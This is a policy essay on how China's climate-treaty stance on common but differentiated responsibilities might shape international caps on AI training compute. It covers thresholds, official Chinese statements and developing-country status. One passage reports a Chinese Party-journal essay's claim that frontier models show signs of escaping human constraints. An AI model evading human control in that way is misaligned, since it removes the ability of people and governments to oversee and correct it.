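# Common but differentiated responsibilities: China's climate-treaty record as a guide to limits on AI compute

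## Differentiated treaty duties and compute caps: the background

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law under which all states share a duty to address a global problem, but how much each owes depends on its responsibility for the problem and its means of dealing with it. China has negotiated under this principle as a developing country since 1992, and for most of that time it has had lighter or later duties than the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union.

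No treaty yet applies CBDR to artificial intelligence. Some researchers, and since September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, want to slow the development of the most capable systems, and one way to do that is to limit compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Such a limit could hardly leave China out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Anyone drafting a limit meant to last therefore has to work out what China's obligations would be, a kind of question Chinese negotiators have dealt with for more than thirty years.

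### Two grounds for owing more

Governments included the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" in Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under the principle, states have these responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

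Principle 7 rests on two grounds. The first is past contribution, meaning that countries that did more of the damage should do more to repair it. This works much like liability, since a country's responsibility grows with every tonne it emits and does not shrink if the country later becomes poorer. The second is present means. On this ground, responsibility depends on wealth and technical skill, so a poor country that becomes rich should expect its share to rise. A government can accept one ground and reject the other, as the United States did at Rio. Its delegation put on record that it accepted a leadership role based on American wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that implied liability or reduced the duties of developing countries.

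In 1992 the distinction made little practical difference to China, which was poor and had emitted little per person, so both grounds justified light duties. Much of the later dispute over China's status arose because the two grounds stopped supporting the same duties.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted the same year, turned the principle into treaty law. In Article 3.1 the parties agreed that they should protect the climate "on the basis of equity", in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should take the lead. The words "and respective capabilities" state the means ground separately. The negotiators moved past contribution from the operative sentence to the preamble, where they noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of historical and current emissions.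 Article 3.1 uses "should", which is weaker than "shall", and does not by itself oblige any country to cut emissions. Cuts depend on differentiated obligations, meaning treaty duties that differ between groups of countries in size, timing, form or support received. For those, the negotiators needed lists of which countries belonged to each group.

Four treaties make up most of the record:

- 1987, the Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that qualified under Article 5 received a grace period, a fixed delay, of ten years. The phrase CBDR did not exist yet, but the practice did.
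- 1992, the UNFCCC. All parties took on general duties, and industrialised countries took on extra ones.
- 1997, the Kyoto Protocol. Industrialised countries accepted binding emission targets. China had none.
- 2015, the Paris Agreement. Every party, China included, writes its own climate pledge, a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. CBDR survives in the text with a qualifier, "in the light of different national circumstances".

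### What a compute cap would limit

Compute is measured in chips or in operations. The unit for operations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one multiplication or addition. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and the power of a cluster of chips is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, which most proposals use as their reference chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that peak, 100,000 H100s complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁷ in nearly ten months.

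Compute is easier to limit than the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hard to see. Chips are expensive physical objects, a frontier developer needs thousands of them, and they come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*: one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic chips. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from coal plants, cement kilns and cars all over the world, so on this one point a compute treaty looks easier than a climate treaty.

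In another respect, differentiation looks harder for compute than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much warming in 2030 as it did in 1990, but 10²⁴ FLOP will train a better model in 2030 than it does now. Algorithms and data keep improving, so a fixed compute limit becomes looser over time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangers, and Scher and colleagues add restrictions on algorithm research to their compute limits for the same reason. A ten-year delay, which the ozone treaty could tolerate, would therefore be a very different concession under a compute treaty.

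A compute cap, an agreed upper limit, can apply to three different quantities, and each would land on China in its own way.

A cap on single training runs forbids any run above a set number of FLOP. It stops the largest projects but does not limit how many chips a country owns. The burden falls on whoever is at the frontier, so a country whose developers train smaller models can sign without giving up much, at least at first.

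A cap on total chips limits how many a country may hold or how many factories may make. It is the compute limit most like a national emissions budget, and it raises the same dispute over shares. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million, or between 5 and 6 percent, are in Chinese hands. China's true share may be higher, since another 3.36 million chips belong to smaller or unknown owners. A freeze at present holdings would lock in roughly that share, and China would be unlikely to consider it fair.

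The remaining option caps the share of compute that goes to research on more capable AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a ceiling of 15 percent from January 2027. Each AI company would log its workloads, sort them by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the split, which an independent auditor would check. In their example of an unrestricted company, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by a year. They think a year is probably too little, and want governments to use it to build something more durable. They acknowledge that "capabilities" is hard to define precisely.

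The proposal addresses companies, so a treaty would have to convert it into a duty of states. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that equal percentages preserve whatever inequality exists on the day of signing. If American firms own ten times as many chips as Chinese firms, an identical 15 percent ceiling leaves the American research effort ten times larger.

### Thresholds in existing proposals

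The July 2026 comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory covers eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, specify numerical thresholds. One is the November draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops in time. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

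| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Limits on clusters of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
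| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

The loosest ban would allow a thousand times as much compute as the strictest, and the choice between them largely determines whether China would give anything up. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is four times the MIRI limit, but a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have let its developer train a model with 250 times as much compute.

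The limit of 16 chips makes sense because an unmonitored cluster that small would need years to reach the ban threshold, though it could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of peak need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would start, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban would. Scher and colleagues set a separate ban at 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model, and they expect negotiators to revise all of these numbers.

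Under the MIRI draft, the United States, China and every later member would have the same duties and face the same thresholds. For each of the other three proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten record a single set of figures, with no separate tier for developing countries. None of the thresholds in their comparison caps a country's total stock of chips, although two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production. People who write about compute limits have mostly skipped the question of whether all countries should have the same duties, which took up much of the climate negotiators' time. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, and concede that these may become constraints before the technical limits do.

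The MIRI draft does give states different amounts of power. The United States and China would be the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and the draft gives special weight to their independent efforts to verify compliance. Other states would join later, drawn by security and by access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or pushed by sanctions. China would thus hold top rank but get no relief from treaty duties, which is close to the reverse of its position under Kyoto. It is far from clear whether Beijing would like this exchange. The United States would also give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

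### Where politics stood in late 2026

No government is known to be negotiating a compute cap. As of early December 2026, public accounts of the talks between Washington and Beijing mention no limit on training runs, chip stocks or research. So far there is only a public argument about slowing AI down and a limited diplomatic channel.

Calls to pace AI development grew louder in September 2026. On 10 September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their coming AI dialogue. That weekend, the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of such companies signed a separate statement. They asked for the tools to pace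 AI development deliberately, but did not ask for a cap. Leicht also notes that the industry had not agreed on what "paced" would mean, and that allocating compute was only one possibility. President Trump showed no interest in pacing, and Beijing rejected the idea.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September officials held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced a standing arrangement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication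 channel for incidents, but its fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a condition that a binding cap with inspectors would violate.

The two presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The remark is the closest thing to a presidential opening, but there is little detail to support it. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds hardly any,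 as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. The press conference left Ordoñez (2026) with the impression that Trump had few results to offer, as described in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*. The one concrete item came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. By 28 November neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

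Meanwhile, the United States limits Chinese compute without China's consent. It uses export controls, national rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The best chip that Chinese buyers can license is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent described all this in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and added that China had ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips. The controls complicate any appeal to CBDR, because if China claims lesser means, it can say that the United States is partly the cause. The next Trump–Xi meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

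### The decisions a drafter faces

A drafter who wants to be ready before governments are should first establish whether China is asking for parity with the United States in AI governance, a developing country's easier terms, or both. The drafter then faces a series of choices that environmental negotiators have already had to make, each building on the ones before it.

1. Which countries count as developing, and what moves a country out of the group?
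2. Does that group get an exemption, as under Kyoto, or does each member write its own pledge, as under Paris?
3. How should negotiators measure a fair share? Population and past use give very different answers.
4. What form should the limit take? China's climate pledges have used carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output) and a peaking pledge (a promise that emissions will stop growing by a stated year). A fixed ceiling is the stricter alternative.
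5. How long a delay can late starters have, when the same FLOP buys more capability each year?
6. What do they receive in return: money, technology, or the chips themselves?
7. Who pays for it?
8. How do the other parties check compliance, a job that becomes harder as the threshold falls?

Even with good answers to all eight questions, a treaty would need some ministry, company or research community inside China to want the limit. The comparison with climate also needs testing. Terms that worked for climate may fail for compute, because a compute cap would divide up a source of military and economic power rather than the cost of a cleanup.

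## Reading what China asks for in AI governance

Chinese officials have talked about AI governance often since 2023, but hardly ever about limiting compute. Anyone drafting a cap has to infer Beijing's likely position from statements on other subjects, mostly rights, aid and export controls. A drafter who gives a professor's article the same weight as a president's speech can easily get that position wrong.

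### Which statements carry weight

A sensible order ranks Chinese sources by how far they commit the government.

1. Leaders' speeches and government documents state policy, and Chinese negotiators will seldom contradict them in a formal meeting.
2. Party journals explain and extend the leaders' line. The most important is *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Negotiators may borrow from it but do not have to.
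3. Expert reports from state-backed bodies show which ideas officials are willing to see in circulation. Many of these ideas go no further.
4. Individual scholars speak for themselves. The state broadcaster CGTN published Xiao's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) with a note that the opinions were the author's and not necessarily its own.

Scholars' views are more informative when they agree with each other and with the government. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily reports in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* that all three favour a framework centred on the United Nations, which is also official policy.

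Ranking sources also keeps a drafter from being misled by headlines. In July 2026 China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on security in cyberspace. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for respect for "digital sovereignty" and a right for each country to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, covered the paper under the headline *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026). The ministry's request was narrower than that, and the phrase "equal AI sovereignty" does not appear in its paper. A drafter who relied on the headline might prepare for a demand for equal capability, which the ministry did not make.

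### Equal rights and equal rules

The founding text is the *全球人工智能治理倡议* (*Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it wants them to have equal rights, equal opportunities and "equal rules" in AI development and governance. The State Council Information Office's June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, uses the same three terms for global governance as a whole.

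The phrase "equal rules" is weak evidence that China won't ask for easier terms. Taken literally, it supports a single training threshold for everyone and rules out differentiated obligations, which are unequal by definition. But the ministry uses it in a sentence about giving developing countries more representation and a stronger voice, so it may mean only that no group of countries should write the rules for the rest. Chinese officials also defend both sovereign equality and CBDR in the white paper, and evidently see no contradiction between them.

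How well a cap fits with the right to develop AI depends on what it limits. A ban on training runs above a set size would restrict every country's right in the same way. A freeze on chip stocks would restrict countries unequally because it would lock in China's small share, and a Chinese official could object by quoting the 2023 text almost word for word.

In the position paper, the ministry also writes that countries may choose their AI technologies "in light of their respective national conditions", which closely resembles the qualifier that the Paris Agreement attaches to CBDR. The phrase applies to the choice of technology, not the size of anyone's duties, but a negotiator could easily stretch it to cover duties.

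### The AI divide and China's side of it

Chinese officials talk most about the "AI divide", the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. In 2024 China promoted a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which meant help for countries with weaker capabilities. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, though such resolutions do not bind states. The Chinese government followed in July 2025 with an action plan for global AI governance. Its preamble describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", in the English text that Digital Watch published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

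China's diplomats took up the same theme in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), Ambassador Jia Guide asked for a focus on capacity-building, with the UN as the main channel. Jia also defended countries' right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". A day earlier, deputy ambassador Shen Jian called for equal participation by all countries and more cooperation on training and applications, as Xinhua reported in *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

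The most authoritative statement is Xi's (2026) Shanghai speech of 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Xi called for helping "Global South countries with capacity building" and for governments to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The last phrase resembles the climate argument that early industrialisers owe more because of their past emissions, but Xi was referring to an injustice that governments might still create by leaving poorer countries without AI. On this argument, no country yet owes more because of what it did in the past, so the argument justifies aid more readily than it justifies a smaller obligation for China.

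*携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026) ("Jointly Building a Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem"), a commentary on Qiushi's website (求是网), comes closer to claiming that developers owe the world access to AI because the world supplied the material for it. The commentator argues that training data compile the work of every civilisation, that neural networks rest on decades of research around the world, and that hundreds of millions of users help improve the models. AI should therefore not become "a game for rich countries and rich people". Chinese developers depend on the same shared inputs, however, so they would owe access too. The commentator also notes with satisfaction that Chinese models are among the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, which does not read as a request for special help.

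China's own place in the divide is hard to find in these texts. In the *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of venture capital in the sector. Most developing countries, on this account, are in effect outside AI development. China fits neither description, because it calls itself a developing country but produces some of the world's leading open models.

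Xi presented China as a "responsible major country" that supplies public goods, and announced training places and shared AI applications for developing countries. On the day of the speech, China's planning agency and other departments issued an international cooperation plan that includes better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Qing Yuan likewise wants compute support for developing countries, but none of these texts lists China among the countries that need it.

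### Objections to controls and openings for limits

China complains most consistently about technology restrictions. In 2023 the ministry opposed using "technology monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries' development, and it condemned malicious cuts to the AI supply chain. In Shanghai, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to placing one country's security above that of others. His speech named no country, but *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) connects the remarks to American restrictions on advanced technology.

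Lower-ranking sources are blunter. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of imposing round after round of unilateral export controls, and the commentator for Qiushi's website accuses them of trying to monopolise high-end chips and compute, which raises training costs for developing countries. Another Chinese commentary, in a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, says certain countries turn governance "into a tool for maintaining their own competitive advantage". An American proposal for a compute cap would probably draw the same accusation immediately, especially if Washington kept its chip controls.

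China has also built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that it can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group for cooperation on AI supply chains. If Chen is right, China and the United States are unlikely to negotiate a cap there. The organisation may matter more as a place for China to gather support for the terms it wants developing countries to have.

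None of this means Beijing rejects limits in principle. Xi and the ministry both want AI to remain under human control at all times. In the 2023 text, the ministry asked for tiered, risk-based management and supported discussion of an international AI governance body within the UN. In 2026 it also called for global standards for testing how risky large models are. Qing Yuan goes further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This is close to the reasoning behind the strictest compute proposals, although it comes from a Party journal, not a government document.

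The third part of the essay is less encouraging about timing. It also appeared separately as 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Jointly Building a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System"), which recommends that countries start with the easy things and build trust through work on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because broad agreement is out of reach for now. A compute cap between rivals would come at the end of that sequence.

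### The expert report that names CBDR

One Chinese-led text, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), does bring CBDR into AI governance. The World Internet Conference's AI committee published it in November 2025, and it has also circulated as a preprint since November 2026. The conference began as an annual Chinese event and is now an international organisation with more than 240 members.

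Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project. The long list of contributors includes people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, ZTE and Chinese state research bodies, along with academics from Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil. Some supplied text and others only comments, so the list does not show who endorsed what. The writing group came from the Beijing institute, the World Internet Conference itself and bodies linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The report therefore belongs in the third tier, as a serious proposal from well-connected people that the Chinese government has not adopted as its position.

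The group argues that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens under rules they had little say in writing. It proposes a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", which would assign obligations according to a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", roughly how well its institutions can regulate AI. The appendix lists two models for this mechanism, the UNFCCC's principle of CBDR and the WTO's special and differential treatment, which gives developing members easier terms under trade rules. Another row of the appendix lists CBDR as a model for consultations that include countries at every stage of development.

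These are general governance duties, such as assessing risks and complying with international rules. The group suggests no quantities, deadlines or list of countries, and does not explain how the three criteria would combine. China's share depends heavily on how they do. By its own account China is a developing country, which would reduce its share. But its technological capacity is among the highest in the world, and it already has rules for labelling AI-generated content and a national AI safety framework, so the other two criteria would increase its share. The group also wants "technologically leading developers" to take responsibility for risk assessment and governance of frontier models, and several of those developers are Chinese.

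All three criteria measure a country's present means and leave out past contribution, the other ground for CBDR. CBDR based on means alone protects China less as its AI industry advances, so a drafter should not assume that a Chinese proposal to differentiate would excuse China from obligations.

The paper cites Stanford University's *AI Index* to show that American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's, so its authors may well see China as behind themselves. (The ratio is right, but the paper's dollar figures are a tenth of Stanford's, which are $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion.) On that comparison, the heaviest duties would fall on the United States.

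Unequal access is one of the two main ways the report discusses computing power. According to the World Internet Conference, countries of the Global North own 75 percent of the most powerful supercomputers, while Africa owns less than 1 percent. Relative to income, graphics processors often cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in developed countries. The group wants development banks and private investors to help pay for computing centres in poorer countries, and an orderly flow of compute across borders.

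The other is control, where the group comes closer to discussing a cap. It proposes international rules for "critical resources", including computing power and chips, to reduce misuse at the source. Companies would have to share information about risks at several stages, including the allocation of computing resources. In an emergency, governments could jointly suspend hazardous research. A drafter could use these ideas as a basis for monitoring large training runs. But the group proposes no cap on compute, and its stated aim for the critical resources is "equitable and controllable access", which combines control with a promise of supply.

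The appendix lists the WTO's work on fair access to resources and the common standards of the aviation and shipping organisations as models for governing compute, but it does not list CBDR. Anyone who cites the report as a Chinese call for differentiated compute limits is combining two proposals that it presents separately.

### Three readings of the record

No official Chinese text asks for a higher threshold or a later deadline for China, though some of the language could be read as a request for easier terms as a developing country. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office calls China "the largest developing country" and promises that it will always belong to the Global South. Qing Yuan wants AI governance to start from countries' different stages of development. The essay uses those differences to argue that countries have a right to choose their own regulatory models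 rather than follow a single template, and does not ask for lighter duties. The white paper also repeats an announcement that China will seek no new special and differential treatment in WTO negotiations. China can still keep the benefits it already has, but the policy is moving away from special treatment.

A second reading is that China wants parity with the United States. Its complaints about monopoly and export controls fit this reading well, as does its language of equal rights. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, which has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington, calls the two countries "two major AI powers" that should work together. Official texts, however, claim equality for every state rather than for two great powers. Parity could also mean the same rules, the same access to chips or the same number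 of chips. The official record supports the view that China wants the same rules and open access, but it contains no demand for an equal number of chips.

The third possibility is that China speaks for the Global South without claiming lighter obligations for itself. This fits the official statements best. Xi and the diplomats in Geneva ask for capacity and influence on behalf of developing countries, and they present China as a provider. This position demands little of China and wins it partners, and Beijing can still invoke its developing-country status later.

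No official Chinese text is known to apply CBDR to compute. Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the July 2026 position paper applies the principle to AI. The white paper is the most telling case because the State Council Information Office affirms CBDR in its passage on climate but asks only for cooperation and assistance to developing countries in the passage on AI that follows.

Even so, this silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government has little reason to ask for an exemption from a duty that does not exist. Chinese officials have been discussing how to share AI, and nobody has yet shown them a draft that would stop a Chinese company from training a model. The third reading is probably right about present policy, but a restrictive proposal could quickly make the first one right.

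American officials could find out more by asking in the new dialogue between the two governments. Suppose they asked about the strictest published limit, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Chinese negotiators who wanted looser terms for China would ask for a higher figure or a later start than the United States. Negotiators who wanted parity would accept the same figure for both countries but insist on an end to chip controls and reject any freeze of chip stocks at present levels. If China meant to speak for poorer countries, its negotiators could accept 10²⁴ for China and ask for compute access and lighter reporting duties for those countries. Drafters could learn from the answer whether the treaty needs a separate tier for developing countries and whether China expects to be in it.

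## Deciding which countries count as developing

A compute treaty that gave developing countries easier terms would need a rule for deciding which countries qualify. Negotiators can write a fixed list, as they did for climate. Officials can measure each country against a threshold, as the World Bank does with income. Or governments can declare their own status, as they do at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China still falls on the poorer side by all three methods. But it is close to crossing the World Bank's line for high-income countries, and Chinese state media already argue that crossing it would not make China a developed country.

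### The climate list

The UNFCCC's negotiators sorted countries by listing them by name. Annex I listed the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich market economies, and former Soviet-bloc countries that were moving to markets. Annex II, a subset of Annex I, listed the richer OECD members, which also had to help pay for climate action in poorer countries. All other parties, including China, became non-Annex I countries. UNFCCC's *China*, the country's entry on the convention's website, still describes it that way.

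The negotiators had past emissions and wealth in mind, but they set no test based on either. *A Matter of principle*, a December 2025 report by Van Schaik, Dams and Pauw for the Dutch China Knowledge Network, points out that nobody defined when a country had become capable enough to be reclassified. The parties could review the lists, but under Article 4.2(f) of the convention any change needs the approval of the country concerned. A country could therefore choose to stay outside Annex I however rich it became.

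In 1998 Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take on emission targets, which would have brought them into Annex I. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) reports that other developing countries blocked the move because they feared a precedent. The countries that did join Annex I were European. Six, including the Czech Republic and Slovenia, joined in 1997, and Malta later asked to join. No EU member that started outside Annex II has asked to join it and take on the duty to pay, so China is not alone in preferring the cheaper category.

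Castro and colleagues argue that the Annex I list pushed the two camps further apart, because members of a group meet separately and agree on a position before they face the other side, and because an exemption gives them a shared privilege to defend. To test this, they used daily reports on about 90 days of talks between December 2007 and December 2009 to count how often each of 173 countries and coalitions spoke in support of nine prominent ones, among them China, India, the United States and the EU. They then compared similar countries on either side of the line and found that Annex I membership still influenced whom a country supported. The evidence is fairly thin, since the reports cover only open sessions and the average delegation backed fewer than 1 percent of any prominent party's statements, but it fits what happened to Argentina.

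Ella (2017), in *China and the United Nations framework convention on climate change*, argues that by placing China outside Annex I, the parties gave it the role of a developing country in climate talks and legitimized its reluctance to accept binding commitments. Annex I probably did not create that reluctance, because Chinese leaders at the time put growth ahead of climate policy anyway, but it gave them a treaty text to cite.

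Other governments then tried to get rid of the list. Van Schaik and colleagues, drawing on Ella, date the first attempt to the 2007 conference in Bali. Two years later, in Copenhagen, some parties called for binding commitments from all large emitters, and by 2015 the negotiators in Paris had stopped using the annexes to assign duties. They still set different expectations for "developed" and "developing" countries but defined neither term, so China no longer needed the list to keep its status as a developing country.

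### The dispute over China's status

The case for counting China as a developing country starts with income per head. In 2024 its GDP per head was about €12,300, less than a third of the EU's €39,700. There is also a wide gap between the coastal cities and the countryside. According to World Bank data cited by van Schaik and colleagues, 17 percent of the population lived on less than $6.85 a day in 2021. Avathari (2025), in *China's Utilization of the Paris Agreement's 'CBDR-RC' Principle*, adds that China's score on the UN's Human Development Index is "high" but not "very high". China also industrialised late, and its diplomats cite developed countries' earlier emissions when asking those countries to do more.

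The case against counting China as a developing country rests on the size of its economy and emissions, and on how fast they have grown. China has the world's second-largest economy. It passed the United States as the largest annual emitter of carbon dioxide in 2006, and by 2022 it emitted more than twice as much. The argument that China industrialised late has also weakened, since an analysis by the website Carbon Brief, cited by van Schaik and colleagues, found that China's emissions have now caused more warming than the EU's. Some developing countries also object to being grouped with China. During the 2024 dispute over who should pay for climate action, Nigeria's environment minister said that China and India did not belong in the same category as African countries.

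More data won't settle which countries count as developing, because one side uses per-person figures and the other uses national totals. The argument from regional poverty is weaker for compute than for carbon, because cutting coal use eliminates jobs in poor mining areas, while a cap on training runs would mostly restrict a few well-funded companies.

Chinese leaders often defend their country's developing status without citing statistics. In 2023 Xi said that China would always be a developing country, although he also wants it to reach the level of a mid-range developed country by 2035. Van Schaik and colleagues explain this contradiction by treating the status as part of the identity of the People's Republic, whose leaders have tied it to the developing world since the 1950s. They suggest that American pressure hardened Xi's language, because a bill in Congress that year would have made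 the State Department campaign against China's status. That may have contributed, but foreign minister Wang Yi had already made the same "always" claim in 2020. Either way, drafters should assume that Beijing will keep the label after China's income passes any threshold other governments choose.

### A measured threshold

The World Bank sorts economies each year by gross national income per head. It adjusts the thresholds for inflation and smooths exchange-rate swings over three years. Countries move between groups without anyone's permission. For the year to June 2027, the high-income group starts above $14,375, and six countries moved up, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026*, a summary from an Indian exam-preparation service. China is still in the upper-middle-income group, as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* notes.

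Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn't Want to Join the Ranks* (2026) reported in October that China was nearing high-income status, which would conflict with its image as a champion of the Global South. Within days, Global Times' *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026) replied that a high-income country is not the same as a developed one. The newspaper warned against narratives that "impose obligations that exceed its current phase of development" and separate China from other developing countries.

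The editorial has a point, since the World Bank's line measures only income, and crossing it would not change China's position in any climate or trade treaty. But *Kina inte längre "utvecklingsland"* (Augustin, 2026) reported in July that the Bank would soon stop providing new money to China.

Poorer governments dislike income tests for a different reason. Naidu (2026) reports in *MC14 in Yaoundé* that the African Group rejects them in WTO debates because they miss structural weaknesses, such as dependence on exporting a few commodities. The Montreal Protocol instead tests developing countries on their consumption of the controlled chemicals per head. A compute treaty could similarly measure the chips or models it would limit.

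### Self-declaration and the 2025 trade decision

WTO agreements contain no legal definition of a developing country, so members declare their own status. Lenk writes in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that the status brings longer transition periods, reduced commitments and help with building capacity. Naidu cites a British estimate that over 75 percent of members have access to this special and differential treatment.

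Other members can still bargain over the privileges a country gets by declaring itself developing. When China negotiated its entry to the WTO, the United States opposed the developing-country label and China insisted on it. In 1996 the EU stopped contesting the label and proposed negotiating China's obligations sector by sector. China then got developing-country exemptions in some areas and accepted heavier obligations in others, such as intellectual property and industrial subsidies. It joined in 2001 as a developing member with fewer privileges than most. Its allowance for minor subsidies, for example, is 8.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for other developing members.

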